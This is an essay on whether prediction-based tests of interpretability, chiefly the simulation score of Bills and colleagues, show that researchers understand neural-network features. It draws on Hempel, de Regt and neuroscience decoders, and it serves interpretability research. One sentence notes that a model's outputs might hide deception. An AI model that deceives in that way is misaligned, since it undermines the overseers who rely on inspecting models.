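# Does predicting a network feature's activations amount to understanding it?

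## How prediction became a test of understanding a feature

Interpretability researchers try to work out what goes on inside neural networks. They often divide a network into small parts, called features, and write a short description of each, such as "mentions of films". They commonly test a description by giving it to a person or a language model, along with some new text, and checking how well that person or model predicts when the feature will respond. If the predictions are accurate, many researchers treat the feature as understood. Whether they should depends partly on what the test measures and what understanding is.

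### Features, activations and sparse autoencoders

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token passes through a stack of layers, and at every layer the network holds a long list of numbers for it. This list, called the activation vector, is the network's internal state at that layer and position. *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a research announcement from Anthropic, compares these numbers to neural activity in the brain, which is also hard to decode.

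The simplest kind of feature is a neuron, a single unit that outputs one number. A feature can also be a direction in the network's internal state, that is, a weighted sum of many of the numbers that make up that state. Either kind of feature has one value at each token, called its activation, which measures how strongly the feature responds there.

Neurons make awkward features because many of them respond to several unrelated things. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, give the standard explanation, known as superposition: a language model represents more concepts than its activation vectors have entries, so different concepts have to share neurons. Researchers try to undo this sharing with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a separate model that they train to rewrite an activation vector $h$ as a sum of a few features:

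$$h \approx b + f_1 d_1 + f_2 d_2 + \dots + f_m d_m$$

Here $b$ is a constant offset, each $d_i$ is a fixed direction, and each $f_i$ is the activation of the corresponding feature, which is zero or positive. The dictionary contains many more directions than the vector has dimensions, but training pushes nearly all the activations to zero for any given token. *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) uses autoencoders in which at most a few hundred features out of tens of thousands are active at once.

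The rebuilt vector never matches the original exactly, and someone who looks only at the autoencoder's features can't see what it leaves out. *Math for AI safety* (2026), an introduction to the field for mathematicians, raises the deeper question of whether a sparse autoencoder recovers features that the network actually uses or imposes a new coordinate system that merely makes the vectors easier to describe. If it imposes a new coordinate system, someone could describe a feature perfectly and still learn little about the network.

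Researchers want descriptions because a model's outputs can be a poor guide to how it works. OpenAI gave this reason in 2023 when it announced its work on describing neurons, saying that outputs alone might not show whether a model relies on biased rules of thumb or engages in deception. Until then, people had inspected neurons by hand, which isn't feasible for a network with billions of parameters.

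### The method of Bills and colleagues

Checking a description of a neuron is harder than writing one. Researchers who study image networks often show people the images that activate a neuron most strongly and ask whether the description fits them. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) illustrates the weakness of this check with an imaginary neuron that responds to cats and dogs. The descriptions "animal" and "pet" fit its activating images equally well. Only images that don't activate it, such as bears and flamingos, show that "animal" is too broad. A test that asks for predictions on both kinds of image can reveal this mistake.

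*Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) turned prediction into an automatic procedure with three steps. The OpenAI team used GPT-4 to label the 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, a much smaller and older language model.

1. A language model writes a description. Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues (2023), in *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations*, recount how the team ran 60,000 random excerpts of 64 tokens through GPT-2 XL and, for each neuron, found the five excerpts with the highest activations. GPT-4 received these excerpts with the activations written beside the tokens, rescaled to whole numbers from 0 to 10, and summed up the pattern in a phrase. The Decoder's *OpenAI tests whether GPT-4 can explain the workings of AI* quotes one of them: "Fires when referring to movies, characters, and entertainment".

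2. A simulator predicts activations. GPT-4, this time with only the description and some text that it did not see in the first step, assigns a number from 0 to 10 to every token.

3. A program correlates the predicted activations with the actual ones. The result is the simulation score.

The choice of text for the last two steps matters because most neurons respond rarely, so a handful of random excerpts may contain no response. Zhang and Wang describe one version of the test that uses five random excerpts and a second that adds five excerpts that strongly activate the neuron. The second version gives steadier scores but over-represents strong responses.

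Most neurons scored poorly. OpenAI found just over 1,000 neurons, about one in 300, that scored at least 0.8, and said that most of these were not very interesting. GPT-4 also wrote worse descriptions than people did.

Bills and colleagues then used the score to choose features as well as to check descriptions of them. They started from a random direction in the network's internal state, had GPT-4 describe it, adjusted the direction so that its activations better fitted the predictions made from that description, and repeated the cycle. According to Atkinson and Feucht's course notes, *Automated Interpretability* (2024), the directions found this way in one layer scored 0.718 on average, against 0.147 for the neurons in the same layer.

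Correlation was itself a substitute for ablation scoring, a test that takes more compute. In ablation scoring, researchers overwrite a neuron's activations with the predicted ones while the network runs, and measure how much the network's output shifts. They compare this with the shift from replacing the activations with their average. A perfect prediction scores 1, and a prediction no better than the average scores 0. Bills and colleagues regarded ablation scoring as the gold standard, but they found correlation a reasonable proxy and mostly used it instead.

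### The simulation score

The score is the Pearson correlation coefficient. If $a_i$ is the actual activation at token $i$, $p_i$ is the predicted one, and $\bar a$ and $\bar p$ are their averages, then

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (a_i - \bar a)(p_i - \bar p)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i - \bar a)^2}\ \sqrt{\sum_i (p_i - \bar p)^2}}$$

A correlation of 1 means the predictions rise and fall exactly in step with the activations, and a correlation of 0 means they have no linear relation. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, notes that OpenAI's code pools the tokens from all the test excerpts into a single calculation.

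An invented example shows what the number captures. Suppose that the description is "film titles" and that the test text has five tokens.

| | We | saw | Casablanca | with | popcorn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual activation | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| Predicted activation | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

Both rows have an average of 2. The actual activations therefore deviate from their average by −2, −2, 6, −2 and 0, and the predicted ones by −2, −2, 8, −2 and −2. Multiplying the deviations token by token and adding up gives 4 + 4 + 48 + 4 + 0 = 60. The squared deviations add up to 48 for the actual activations and 80 for the predicted ones, so

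$$r = \frac{60}{\sqrt{48 \times 80}} \approx 0.97$$

The simulator missed the response to "popcorn" entirely but still scored within 0.03 of perfect. The strong response to "Casablanca" largely determines the score, while the activation at "popcorn" happens to equal the average and so adds nothing to the numerator. Yet the weak response to "popcorn" may be more informative, because it is some evidence that the feature responds to evenings at the cinema and not just to film titles.

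A simulator that predicted both responses could even score lower. Predicting 10 for both "Casablanca" and "popcorn" gives a score of only about 0.79, because it misses the difference in strength. Halving every prediction, or adding the same amount to each, would leave the score unchanged, because the correlation depends on the pattern of the predictions and not on their absolute level.

### Use since 2023

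Researchers soon extended the method from neurons to the features of sparse autoencoders. Zhang and Wang report that researchers at Anthropic applied it in 2023 to all 4,096 features of one autoencoder, using GPT-4 both to write the descriptions and to simulate activations. Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing features, runs an adapted version on newer models and has produced descriptions such as "the beginning of a new text or document".

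Cost was the main obstacle, since a simulator has to produce a number for every token. In 2024 EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, estimated that it could describe and score 1.5 million features with cheaper tests for about $1,300, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods. Its alternatives to simulation include detection, where a model judges whether a whole passage activates the feature; fuzzing, where it judges whether the right tokens are highlighted; and generation, where it writes new passages meant to activate the feature.

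Prediction remains the standard test. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) calls scores of this kind the dominant way to assess the features of sparse autoencoders. Two papers from November 2026 are typical. *Explanations that Transfer* (2026) studies models for searching medical texts, and correlates a language model's estimates of whether a feature will be active with whether it is active. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) has one language model describe features and a second predict their activations on unseen text, then swaps the two models' roles.

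Anthropic's natural language autoencoder (NLA) extends the idea from a single feature to a whole activation vector. One language model turns the vector into text, and another tries to rebuild the vector from that text alone. The first model is trained to write text that allows a close reconstruction.

### What a high score might show

A simulation score of 0.9 suggests that a description is accurate. Oikarinen and colleagues define the aim of this kind of description as a human-interpretable approximation of the function that takes an input and returns the feature's activation, and correct predictions on new text are direct evidence of that. The strength of the evidence depends on the text. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a 2026 survey of 138 studies by Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, rates successful prediction on unseen examples as moderate support for a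 description. For stronger support, it calls for tests on near misses, meaning texts that resemble the activating ones but should not activate the feature. The choice of examples can also shift the score. When van der Ben and colleagues redrew the activating examples at random, the redraws accounted for 59% of the variation in simulation scores on one small model, while the design of the autoencoder accounted for less than 7%. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, a 2023 audit of GPT-4's descriptions by Huang, Geiger and colleagues, found high error rates even among the most confident ones.

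The score might instead reflect the simulator's ability. The simulator has to apply the description to each text, and applying "film titles" to a sentence about *Casablanca* takes some knowledge of films. EleutherAI found that scores changed with the size of the scoring model even when the description stayed the same. A good description can therefore score poorly because the simulator is weak, and a vague one might score well because a strong simulator infers the intended meaning.

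Successful prediction also doesn't show that a person understands the feature, because the procedure never requires anyone to read the description. With hundreds of thousands of neurons, most descriptions probably go unread. Bills and colleagues considered a related danger, that a description might help the simulator in some way that people cannot follow, and checked that human judges also preferred the descriptions with higher scores. That is reassuring about the wording, but a person can prefer one description to another without being able to use it. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) has crowd workers judge whether a concept is present in each input and correlates their answers with the neuron's activations.

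Finally, the score does not show the network's mechanism, that is, how earlier layers produce the response and what later layers do with it. OpenAI itself warned that its descriptions were "simply describing a correlation" between text and activation. Its example was a neuron that activates on full stops. Such a neuron might signal that the next word needs a capital letter, or it might advance a running count of sentences. The activations would be identical in both cases, so the description "full stops" would get a perfect score either way, and testing it on more text could not distinguish them. That takes a different kind of evidence, such as an intervention, in which researchers change the neuron's activation and observe the effect on the output.

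Researchers who say they understand a feature could mean that they have an accurate description of it, that some model can predict its activations, that they themselves grasp what it responds to, or that they know how it works. Which of these follow from successful prediction?

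## The argument that successful prediction is enough

One answer is that understanding a feature requires nothing beyond successful prediction. Researchers who stop work on a feature once its description scores well act as if this were true, although they seldom argue for it. The best argument for it has three premises:

1. What there is to understand about a feature is a function, the rule that assigns an activation to every input.
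2. To explain why a feature has a certain activation is to show that this activation was to be expected.
3. A predictor that is reliably right about new inputs has the function.

If all three premises are true, a reliable predictor has everything there is to understand about the feature and can use it to explain any particular activation. So the predictor, whether a person, a language model or something else, understands the feature.

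### Is there more to a feature than its function?

Oikarinen and colleagues give the clearest support for treating a feature as a function. Their goal is for a description to be a human-interpretable approximation of the function from inputs to activations. They chose this goal because the usual one, understanding the model better, is too vague to measure.

This supports the argument less than it seems to. Oikarinen and colleagues want a goal that they can measure, but they don't argue that nothing else is worth understanding. For example, they set aside descriptions of what a neuron does to the network's output. They also specify that a description be "human-interpretable". An exact copy of the network would match the function perfectly, but it would be useless as a description because nobody could read it. A simulation score measures only how well a description matches the function, not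 whether people can follow it.

Many researchers also want to know how the network computes the function. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, define mechanistic interpretability as the search for explanations that meet four conditions. Each explanation must concern the network and not the software around it, refer to things that exist inside the network, trace the causal steps from input to output without gaps, and be possible to refute. They call an explanation behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also match the network's at each layer.

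Suppose that two networks each contain a feature that is active exactly when the input is a multiple of nine. One network uses long division, and the other adds up the digits and checks whether the total is a multiple of nine. The description "multiples of nine" predicts both features perfectly, but someone who knows only that description doesn't know how either network identifies those multiples.

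Accurate prediction also does not show that a feature represents what its description mentions. Ayonrinde and Jaburi adopt three conditions for a pattern of activations to represent a property, such as being a film title. The activations must carry information about the property, the network must use that information in its task, and altering the activations must be able to make the network treat an input as having the property when it does not. Accurate prediction is good evidence that the activations carry the information, but finding out whether the network uses it requires an intervention.

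In *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability*, Kästner and Crook (2024) argue that safety depends on knowing a network's functional organisation, meaning how its parts work together to produce its behaviour. One of their examples is CLIP, a network that learned to match images with text from the internet. When researchers stuck a paper label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as a phone. Ordinary reliability tests had not revealed this weakness. Researchers could explain the mistake and predict similar ones once they found neurons in CLIP that respond to text as well as to images.

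The example partly supports the view that prediction is enough, because the researchers learned which inputs activate these neurons, and that is what a description of a feature records. But this explains CLIP's mistake only if we add that the neurons help determine how CLIP classifies the image, and the function from inputs to activations doesn't include that.

A defender could reply that how a network computes a function is a separate topic. A driver can understand what a fuel gauge shows without knowing about the float in the tank. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's view is partly compatible with this reply, since they think the best explanation depends on what its user wants to do with it. Someone who wants to monitor or steer a model may need less detail than someone who wants a guarantee about its behaviour. So some researchers may need to understand only the function. But the argument requires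 the stronger claim that there is nothing else to understand, which seems false.

### Does expecting an activation explain it?

The idea that explaining something means showing that it was to be expected comes from the philosopher Carl Hempel. In Hempel's *Aspects of Scientific Explanation* (1965), an explanation is an argument. Its premises are particular facts $C_1, \dots, C_k$ and general laws $L_1, \dots, L_r$, and its conclusion $E$ describes the event:

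$$C_1, \dots, C_k,\ L_1, \dots, L_r \ \vdash\ E$$

Hempel borrows an example from John Dewey, who noticed while washing up that soap bubbles grew out from under upside-down glasses and then shrank back. The glasses had just come out of hot water and had trapped cool air, and gases expand when they warm up and contract when they cool. These facts and laws imply that the bubbles would grow and then shrink, so someone who knew them beforehand could have predicted it.

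A feature's activation seems to fit this pattern. The text contains the title *Casablanca*, the feature is active on film titles, and so the feature is active here. Hempel requires the general premise to be a law. Laws, unlike accidental generalizations, support claims about what would have happened in other circumstances. The law that gases expand when heated under constant pressure implies that a gas that wasn't heated would have expanded if someone had heated it under constant pressure. If every member of a school board happens to be bald, it doesn't follow that another man would have been bald if he had joined. Descriptions of features can pass this test, and researchers can check this by editing the text and running the network again.

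Hempel and Paul Oppenheim proposed in 1948 that explanation and prediction share one structure, because the same argument can be used to predict an event beforehand or explain it afterward. Philosophers call this the symmetry thesis. Hempel later divided it into two claims. He defended the first, that every adequate explanation could have served as a prediction, but left open the converse, that every adequate prediction could serve as an explanation. The argument that successful prediction is enough depends on this second claim.

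There are well-known counterexamples to that claim. In *The Second Decade (1958-67)*, part of a history of theories of explanation, Salmon describes a barometer whose reading drops sharply before a storm. The drop predicts the storm but doesn't explain it, because atmospheric conditions cause both. He also discusses a flagpole whose shadow's length can be calculated from the pole's height, or the height from the length, given the position of the sun and the fact that light travels in straight lines. Both calculations are sound, but few people would say that the shadow explains the pole's height. Salmon suggests that this is because the pole causes the shadow and not the other way round.

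Similar cases are easy to construct for features. Suppose that OpenAI's full-stop neuron signals that the next word needs a capital letter. Someone who saw only the network's next-token predictions could infer that the neuron was active when the network gave a capital a high probability. The inference might be very reliable, but it would run from effect to cause, like the inference from the shadow to the pole.

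In the barometer case, two effects share one cause, and the same can happen with a feature. Suppose every recipe in the test text lists its ingredients on lines that begin with a dash, and a feature responds to whatever word follows a dash. The description "names of ingredients" predicts the activations perfectly, although the feature doesn't respond to ingredients as such. The writer's decision to list the ingredients caused both the dash and the ingredient to appear.

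Hempel suggests a defence against cases of this kind. Koplik spots, which appear inside the cheeks early in measles, predict the later fever without seeming to explain it. He says this may be because the rule linking them isn't strictly a law, since a small local dose of the virus might produce the spots without the full disease. Similarly, "names of ingredients" would fail on a list of kitchen tools, so a defender could say that it never predicted well and that a better test would have shown this. In some cases, though, no test on text would help. If one feature drives two later features in exactly the same way, each of the later ones predicts the other on every possible text, but neither explains the other. Only changing one of them inside the network could separate them.

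Simulation tests do deal fairly well with another kind of counterexample. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Explanation* gives the example of table salt touched by a witch's wand. All such salt dissolves in water, but the spell has nothing to do with it. A simulator using "salt under a spell" as its description of what dissolves would make errors, because it must also predict what doesn't dissolve and would wrongly include ordinary salt.

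Whether this shows up in the score depends on the measure. Oikarinen and colleagues test their imaginary cat-and-dog neuron on six pictures, three of them of pets. The description "dog" gets a perfect score for precision, the share of pictures fitting the description that activate the neuron, because every dog activates it. It gets only 0.67 for intersection over union, the number of pictures that both fit the description and activate the neuron, divided by the number that do either. "Pet" scores 1 on both. Of the 18 measures that Oikarinen and colleagues tested, only five reliably penalised both overly narrow and overly broad descriptions. Pearson correlation was one of the five, but it failed on a mixture of top-activating and random excerpts, the kind of sample Bills and colleagues had used it on.

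A simulator also avoids the flagpole problem, because it predicts the activation from the text, and the text is a cause of the activation. The closest parallel among Salmon's examples is therefore the tides. Long before Newton, sailors knew how the tides varied with the moon's position and phase. The moon does cause the tides, but the sailors didn't know how, and Salmon concludes that they had no explanation. Hempel quotes a similar thought from Galileo. Gunners had found by experience that a cannon shoots farthest at 45 degrees, and a character in Galileo's dialogue remarks that understanding why is worth far more than the bare information. Galileo could deduce the gunners' rule from general laws of motion. A researcher who knows only that a feature responds to film titles is in much the same position as the gunners. To be in Galileo's position, the researcher would need to derive that response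 from the network's weights.

Hempel also notes that people who ask why may want to know why something happened, or may want a reason to believe that it happened or will happen. Someone who asks why a hurricane should veer out into the Atlantic may only want the grounds for the forecast. An explanation of an event also gives a reason to believe that it occurs, but a reason to believe that it occurs need not explain it. "The text contains a film title, and this feature is usually active on film titles" is an excellent reason to believe that the feature is active, but at best the beginning of an explanation of why it is.

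Philosophers disagree about how much of Hempel's idea to keep, but neither of the two views described here treats expectability as enough for explanation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some philosophers treat it as one ingredient and look for another to add. Others doubt that explanation needs it at all, since "my knee hit the desk and knocked over the inkwell" seems to explain the spill without mentioning any law.

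### Does a reliable predictor have the function?

A predictor that is right about new text seems to capture something more general than its past examples. This is why Oikarinen and colleagues insist that researchers test a description on data they did not use to write it. Constructive empiricism, which Bas van Fraassen put forward in 1980, might seem to turn this intuition into a principle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructive Empiricism* quotes his definition: "Science aims to give us theories which are empirically adequate". A theory is empirically adequate if its claims about observable things are true. A scientist who accepts a theory has to believe only that it is empirically adequate, and can stay neutral about any unobservable things it mentions. If science aims no higher than this, a predictor that gets every activation right seems to be all that a science of the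 feature needs.

Müller, Toborek and colleagues (2026) apply the view to models whose workings people cannot follow in *Scientific Theory of a Black-Box*. They propose building a "scientific theory" of each such model around a simpler surrogate model that people can read. The surrogate has to reproduce every available observation of the black box's behaviour and must be revised after even one mismatch. To show that this is feasible, they wrote an algorithm that builds a set of rules and updates it as observations come in. They don't claim that the rules are the black box's real reasoning.

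Neither version quite supports the premise. Van Fraassen requires an adequate theory to fit all actual observable phenomena, including those nobody ever observes, and no finite test can establish that. Müller and colleagues require only agreement with the observations so far and make no claim about new ones, but the premise is about new inputs. One can also think that science aims at theories that fit the observations without thinking that whatever fits them provides understanding. Müller and colleagues say that their record of a model's behaviour is not an explanation; people get explanations by querying it.

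Applying constructive empiricism to a neural network also requires deciding what counts as observable. Van Fraassen counts only what people can observe unaided, which excludes cells seen under a microscope and presumably a network's activations. Müller and colleagues instead let researchers specify what counts as an observation, which can include additional measurements from the black box. But if a feature's activation counts, there is no obvious reason to exclude activations in earlier layers, which researchers can read just as precisely. A theory that fitted all of these would have to reproduce the network's intermediate steps. It would therefore do much more than predict one feature well, and would come close to meeting Ayonrinde and Jaburi's standard of explanatory faithfulness.

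### The lookup table

The hardest case for the premise is an imaginary lookup table that lists every possible text, with the feature's activation at each token. Anyone who consults the table can predict perfectly. Mathematically, the table is the function, because a function is a pairing of inputs with outputs. Yet someone could look up thousands of entries without noticing that the feature responds to film titles. Perfect prediction therefore shows that the predictor "has the function" only in the sense of having the right output for every input, which doesn't require understanding the feature or grasping the pattern in those outputs.

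A defender might answer that nobody could build such a table. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so the number of possible texts of just 64 tokens is

$$50{,}257^{64} \approx 10^{301}$$

which is vastly more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Any real predictor that does well on new text must have found a shorter method, and some philosophers think that finding one is close to understanding. Ayonrinde and Jaburi draw on Daniel Wilkenfeld's work connecting understanding with compression: people understand a set of observations if they have an explanation that condenses it, from which they could reproduce the data or predict more. But a zip file also condenses data, and as Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out, it isn't obvious that a zip file gives anyone more understanding than the original. The size of the full table shows that a good predictor must compress. It doesn't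 show that the result is something anyone can understand.

A more practical worry is a smaller table, such as a program that stores a million excerpts with their activations and, for each new text, copies the activations from the most similar excerpt. It might predict quite well without containing any general statement about the feature. Hempel discusses a similar case from Israel Scheffler. Measurements on many pieces of metal can justify predicting that the next piece's resistance will rise with its temperature, but they don't explain why it does. Hempel leaves open whether such a prediction tacitly relies on a statistical law, but he holds that an explanation needs general principles and that a prediction might not.

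Müller and colleagues ask little of a theory in other respects, but even they would not accept a bare table, because they require a surrogate whose path from input to output people can trace. They also count compactness and comprehensibility as reasons to prefer one adequate surrogate to another.

### Prediction as evidence and as a requirement

A weaker conclusion survives these objections, which is that successful prediction is evidence of understanding. How strong the evidence is depends on whether a predictor without understanding would have succeeded too. Writing $U$ for "the predictor understands the feature" and $S$ for "it predicts successfully", Bayes' rule gives

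$$\frac{P(U \mid S)}{P(\text{not } U \mid S)} = \frac{P(U)}{P(\text{not } U)} \times \frac{P(S \mid U)}{P(S \mid \text{not } U)}$$

Suppose that predictors that understand a feature succeed 90% of the time. If predictors that don't understand it succeed 10% of the time, a success multiplies the odds that a predictor understands the feature by nine. If they succeed 80% of the time, perhaps because copying from similar excerpts works well, a success multiplies those odds by only about 1.1.

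Kästner and Crook make a related point using the philosopher Deborah Mayo's idea of a severe test. A hypothesis passes a severe test if it fits the data and very probably would have fitted less well if it were false. Their example is Chris Olah and colleagues' work on InceptionV1, a network that classifies images. Some of its neurons seemed to respond to curves, but they might have been responding to a limited set of curved objects. The researchers therefore tried artificial images and found that the neurons in one layer responded to curves of any colour, filled in or not. They also traced the neurons' connections back to the input, through five layers and about 50,000 parameters. One of them then wrote a curve-detection algorithm with the same structure, setting the weights between the neurons by hand, and it responded to the same images much as the original network did.

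That last step compared activations, as simulation scoring does. It supported a claim about mechanism because the handmade network was built from a hypothesis about the mechanism. If a simulator bases its predictions on the description "curves", their success supports the description but provides little evidence about how the network detects curves.

Prediction might be necessary for understanding, even though it isn't enough. This would follow from Hempel's claim that every adequate explanation could have served as a prediction. If an account of a feature gives no reason to expect a high activation on one text and a low one on another, it doesn't explain the difference. So a failure to predict activations would count against a claim to understand the feature, provided the fault lay in the account and not in a weak simulator.

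Michael Scriven objected that some good explanations could not have been used to predict what they explain. Only people with syphilis develop paresis, a form of paralysis, so a patient's syphilis seems to explain the paresis. But few people with syphilis develop paresis, so nobody could have predicted it. Hempel replied that syphilis alone doesn't explain paresis, just as buying a ticket doesn't explain winning a lottery. Some further factor must distinguish the patients who develop it. The same seems true of features. If a feature is active on one film title in twenty, "because it is a film title" leaves out whatever distinguishes that title from the other nineteen, and a poor simulation score is a sign that something is missing.

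Kelp (2015), in *Understanding Phenomena*, doubts that understanding requires an ability to predict. He imagines someone who knows everything but is completely passive and cannot make inferences or predictions. Intuitively, this person still understands everything. The case suggests that understanding doesn't depend on being able to carry out predictions. But the passive knower already knows what every activation will be, so the case doesn't show that someone whose account of a feature gets the activations wrong understands that feature.

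One can also credit descriptions with some understanding without claiming that they explain. Kelp discusses Peter Lipton's argument that people can gain the benefits of an explanation, such as knowledge of causes, without having one. In Galileo's thought experiment, someone imagines a heavy body tied to a light one and sees that a contradiction follows if heavier things fall faster. They come to understand that the rate of fall cannot depend on mass, though the thought experiment doesn't directly explain why. Similarly, someone who reads an accurate description learns something about what causes a feature to be active, even if the description doesn't explain how.

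Kelp holds that understanding comes in degrees, and that we can correctly say people understand something when they know enough about it for the task in question. A researcher sorting features by topic may understand one well enough after reading the description "film titles", while a colleague trying to repair the network does not. Both learn more from this description than they would from an oracle, a device that predicts every activation perfectly without showing how. As Ayonrinde and Jaburi observe, people can believe an oracle's prediction only for reasons external to it, such as the oracle's past accuracy.

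## Oracles, intelligibility and the gap between prediction and comprehension

The philosophers of science de Regt and Dieks (2005), in *A contextual approach to scientific understanding*, argue that science needs more than accurate predictions. They hold that an oracle, however accurate, would not be a scientific theory, because its owner would lack two things we want from a theory. We want "to be able to grasp how the predictions are generated" (quoted in Chirimuuta 2020, *Prediction versus understanding in computationally enhanced neuroscience*), and we want a feel for what the theory implies in particular situations.

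### The criterion of intelligibility

An oracle lacks what De Regt and Dieks call intelligibility. A theory is intelligible to scientists if they can recognise its characteristic consequences qualitatively, without exact calculations. The physicist Werner Heisenberg introduced the idea, and Richard Feynman endorsed it. Chirimuuta illustrates it with a simple model of a visual neuron that is excited by light in a certain region. Anyone who knows the model can say that more light there will produce a stronger response, even if they can't say how much stronger.

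Whether a theory is intelligible depends partly on who is using it. A linguist who reads that a feature responds to "unaccusative verbs" can immediately think of sentences that should activate it, while most programmers can't. The qualities that help people use a theory also vary. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, de Regt examines nearly three centuries of physics in *Understanding Scientific Understanding* (2017) and finds that mechanisms, visual pictures and metaphysical principles each made theories intelligible to some physicists but not in every period.

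De Regt's later *Scientific understanding* (2015) treats understanding as a skill and not as a kind of knowledge. On this view, people understand a phenomenon if they can use a theory to predict how it will behave. The oracle's owner seems at first to meet this standard, since the owner can also produce a prediction on demand, so why doesn't the owner understand?

According to the review, using a theory in de Regt's sense means exercising the judgment and skill needed to build an explanatory model of the case at hand. That includes deciding which factors matter and how the theory applies. The oracle's owner does none of this and only submits a question and reads the answer. Similarly, a ship's passenger with a satellite receiver can report the ship's position as accurately as a trained navigator without having learned to navigate.

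De Regt holds that understanding a phenomenon requires not only skill but also an explanation that rests on an intelligible theory, fits the observations and is free of contradictions. An oracle's predictions fit the observations perfectly, but it supplies no theory on which to base an explanation.

The oracle might still help its owner understand the feature. After submitting thousands of texts, a researcher might notice that the predicted activation rises at film titles and begin to anticipate the answers. The researcher would then have a small theory of the feature, and would still have it if the oracle broke. The argument therefore applies to people who only consult the oracle, and it leaves open how much they could learn by studying its answers.

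### Applying the criterion to a feature

The criterion applies even to a very small theory, such as the description "film titles". Suppose a researcher has read this description, and a colleague is about to run the network on three kinds of text that nobody has tried: a cinema's weekly programme, a tax form and a marine biologist's notes on shark jaws.

Without running anything, the researcher can predict that the programme will produce bursts of activation at the titles, with little in between, and that the tax form will produce almost none. The biologist's notes are harder to predict because *Jaws* is a film, and the description leaves unclear whether the feature responds to the word itself or only to its use as a title. But the researcher can recognise this ambiguity and propose a test, such as comparing the notes with a film review that mentions *Jaws*. Someone with an oracle would get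 the right numbers for all three texts, but only after submitting them, and would have no reason to think that the notes were a more interesting case than the tax form.

The researcher also can't tell from the description whether the activation peaks on the first or last word of a title, or whether a misspelt title would produce a weaker response. These gaps limit how much the researcher understands, but they don't make the description unintelligible, because the criterion requires only qualitative consequences.

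An intelligible description can still be inaccurate. The feature that responds to whatever word follows a dash was mistakenly described as "names of ingredients", and that description is as easy to use as "film titles". This is why de Regt requires a theory to fit the observations as well as to be intelligible.

A simulation score can favour the less intelligible of two descriptions. A two-page description full of exceptions might score higher than "film titles" because a language model can apply every clause, while a person who read it might be unable to predict any of the feature's activations. Researchers who want to know whether people can understand a description have to test that separately.

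The criterion has weaknesses as a general account of understanding. The review objects that a just-so story, invented to fit the facts, could be intelligible, consistent and accurate about everything observed so far without giving anyone understanding. It also says it is unclear what it means for an explanation to rest on a theory. De Regt accepts that a flagpole's shadow, from which its height can be calculated, explains that height in some contexts, and many philosophers would consider this a reason to reject the account. These objections concern whether an intelligible and accurate theory is enough for understanding, so they give no reason to think that the oracle's owner, who lacks an intelligible theory, has understanding.

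### Decoders of the motor cortex

Neuroscientists have built predictors that come close to the imaginary oracle. Chirimuuta's main example is the decoder, a program that uses recordings of neurons firing to steer a robotic limb or a cursor. The recordings come from electrodes implanted in the primary motor cortex, a region involved in controlling movement. Chirimuuta compares three generations of decoder and argues that the changes that made them more accurate also made them less intelligible.

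The first is the population vector algorithm, which Georgopoulos, Schwartz and Kettner published in 1986. It assumes that each neuron has a preferred direction of movement and fires less the further the intended movement is from that direction, following a cosine curve. To decode a movement, the algorithm adds up the preferred directions, weighting each by how strongly its neuron fires:

$$\mathbf{v} = r_1\mathbf{c}_1 + r_2\mathbf{c}_2 + \dots + r_n\mathbf{c}_n$$

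Here $\mathbf{c}_i$ is an arrow of length one in the preferred direction of neuron $i$, and $r_i$ is the neuron's firing rate. If a neuron that prefers "down" fires at a rate of 10 and one that prefers "left" fires at a rate of 3, the decoded movement points down and about 17 degrees to the left. A reader can see without calculating that more firing from the second neuron would turn the movement further left.

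The algorithm rests on the false assumptions that typical neurons follow the cosine curve and that their preferred directions are spread evenly. Because the spread is uneven, the sum is biased towards the directions that more neurons prefer. Yet researchers used the algorithm for nearly three decades, partly because the bias matters less when someone is controlling a device in real time. Chirimuuta calls it highly intelligible, inaccurate as a representation of the motor cortex, and surprisingly useful.

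Wu and colleagues introduced the second kind of decoder, based on the Kalman filter, in 2006. It keeps a linear relation between firing and movement but adds an expectation about where the movement is heading. In simplified form,

$$\hat{x} = x^{*} + K\,(z - Hx^{*})$$

where $x^{*}$ is the movement expected from the path so far, $Hx^{*}$ is the firing that this movement should produce, $z$ is the firing actually recorded, and $K$ determines how far to correct the expectation when the two differ. Brain recordings are noisy, and without smoothing the noise makes a cursor jittery and sends it in the wrong direction. The filter reduces this problem at a small cost in intelligibility, because the same burst of firing can now lead to different movements depending on what came before. A user can still say in which direction a given neuron pushes the estimate.

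The third kind is a recurrent neural network, a network with feedback loops. Sussillo and colleagues trained one to associate neurons' firing with intended movements, without building in any hypothesis about what the neurons represent. In 2012 it reached targets faster than a Kalman filter did. A later version was faster and more accurate than the best Kalman filter then available, and was less affected by day-to-day changes in the neurons' responses. It could also learn from months of recordings, which are too varied for a linear decoder to fit well. But its builders couldn't describe, even roughly, how the neurons' firing related to the speed of an intended movement. The trained network's function relating the two is spread across the connection weights in a form that nobody can read.

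Research on vision followed a similar course. Early models treated cells in the retina and the visual cortex as adding up the light in some regions and subtracting the light in others. They predicted responses to dots and bars fairly well but failed on photographs and films. Later models that added interactions between neurons also fell short on natural images. Convolutional networks, which transformed image recognition, did much better. McIntosh and colleagues trained one on recordings of retinal cells responding to visual noise, like the "snow" on an untuned television. Unlike the earlier models, it could then predict the cells' responses to natural scenes fairly well.

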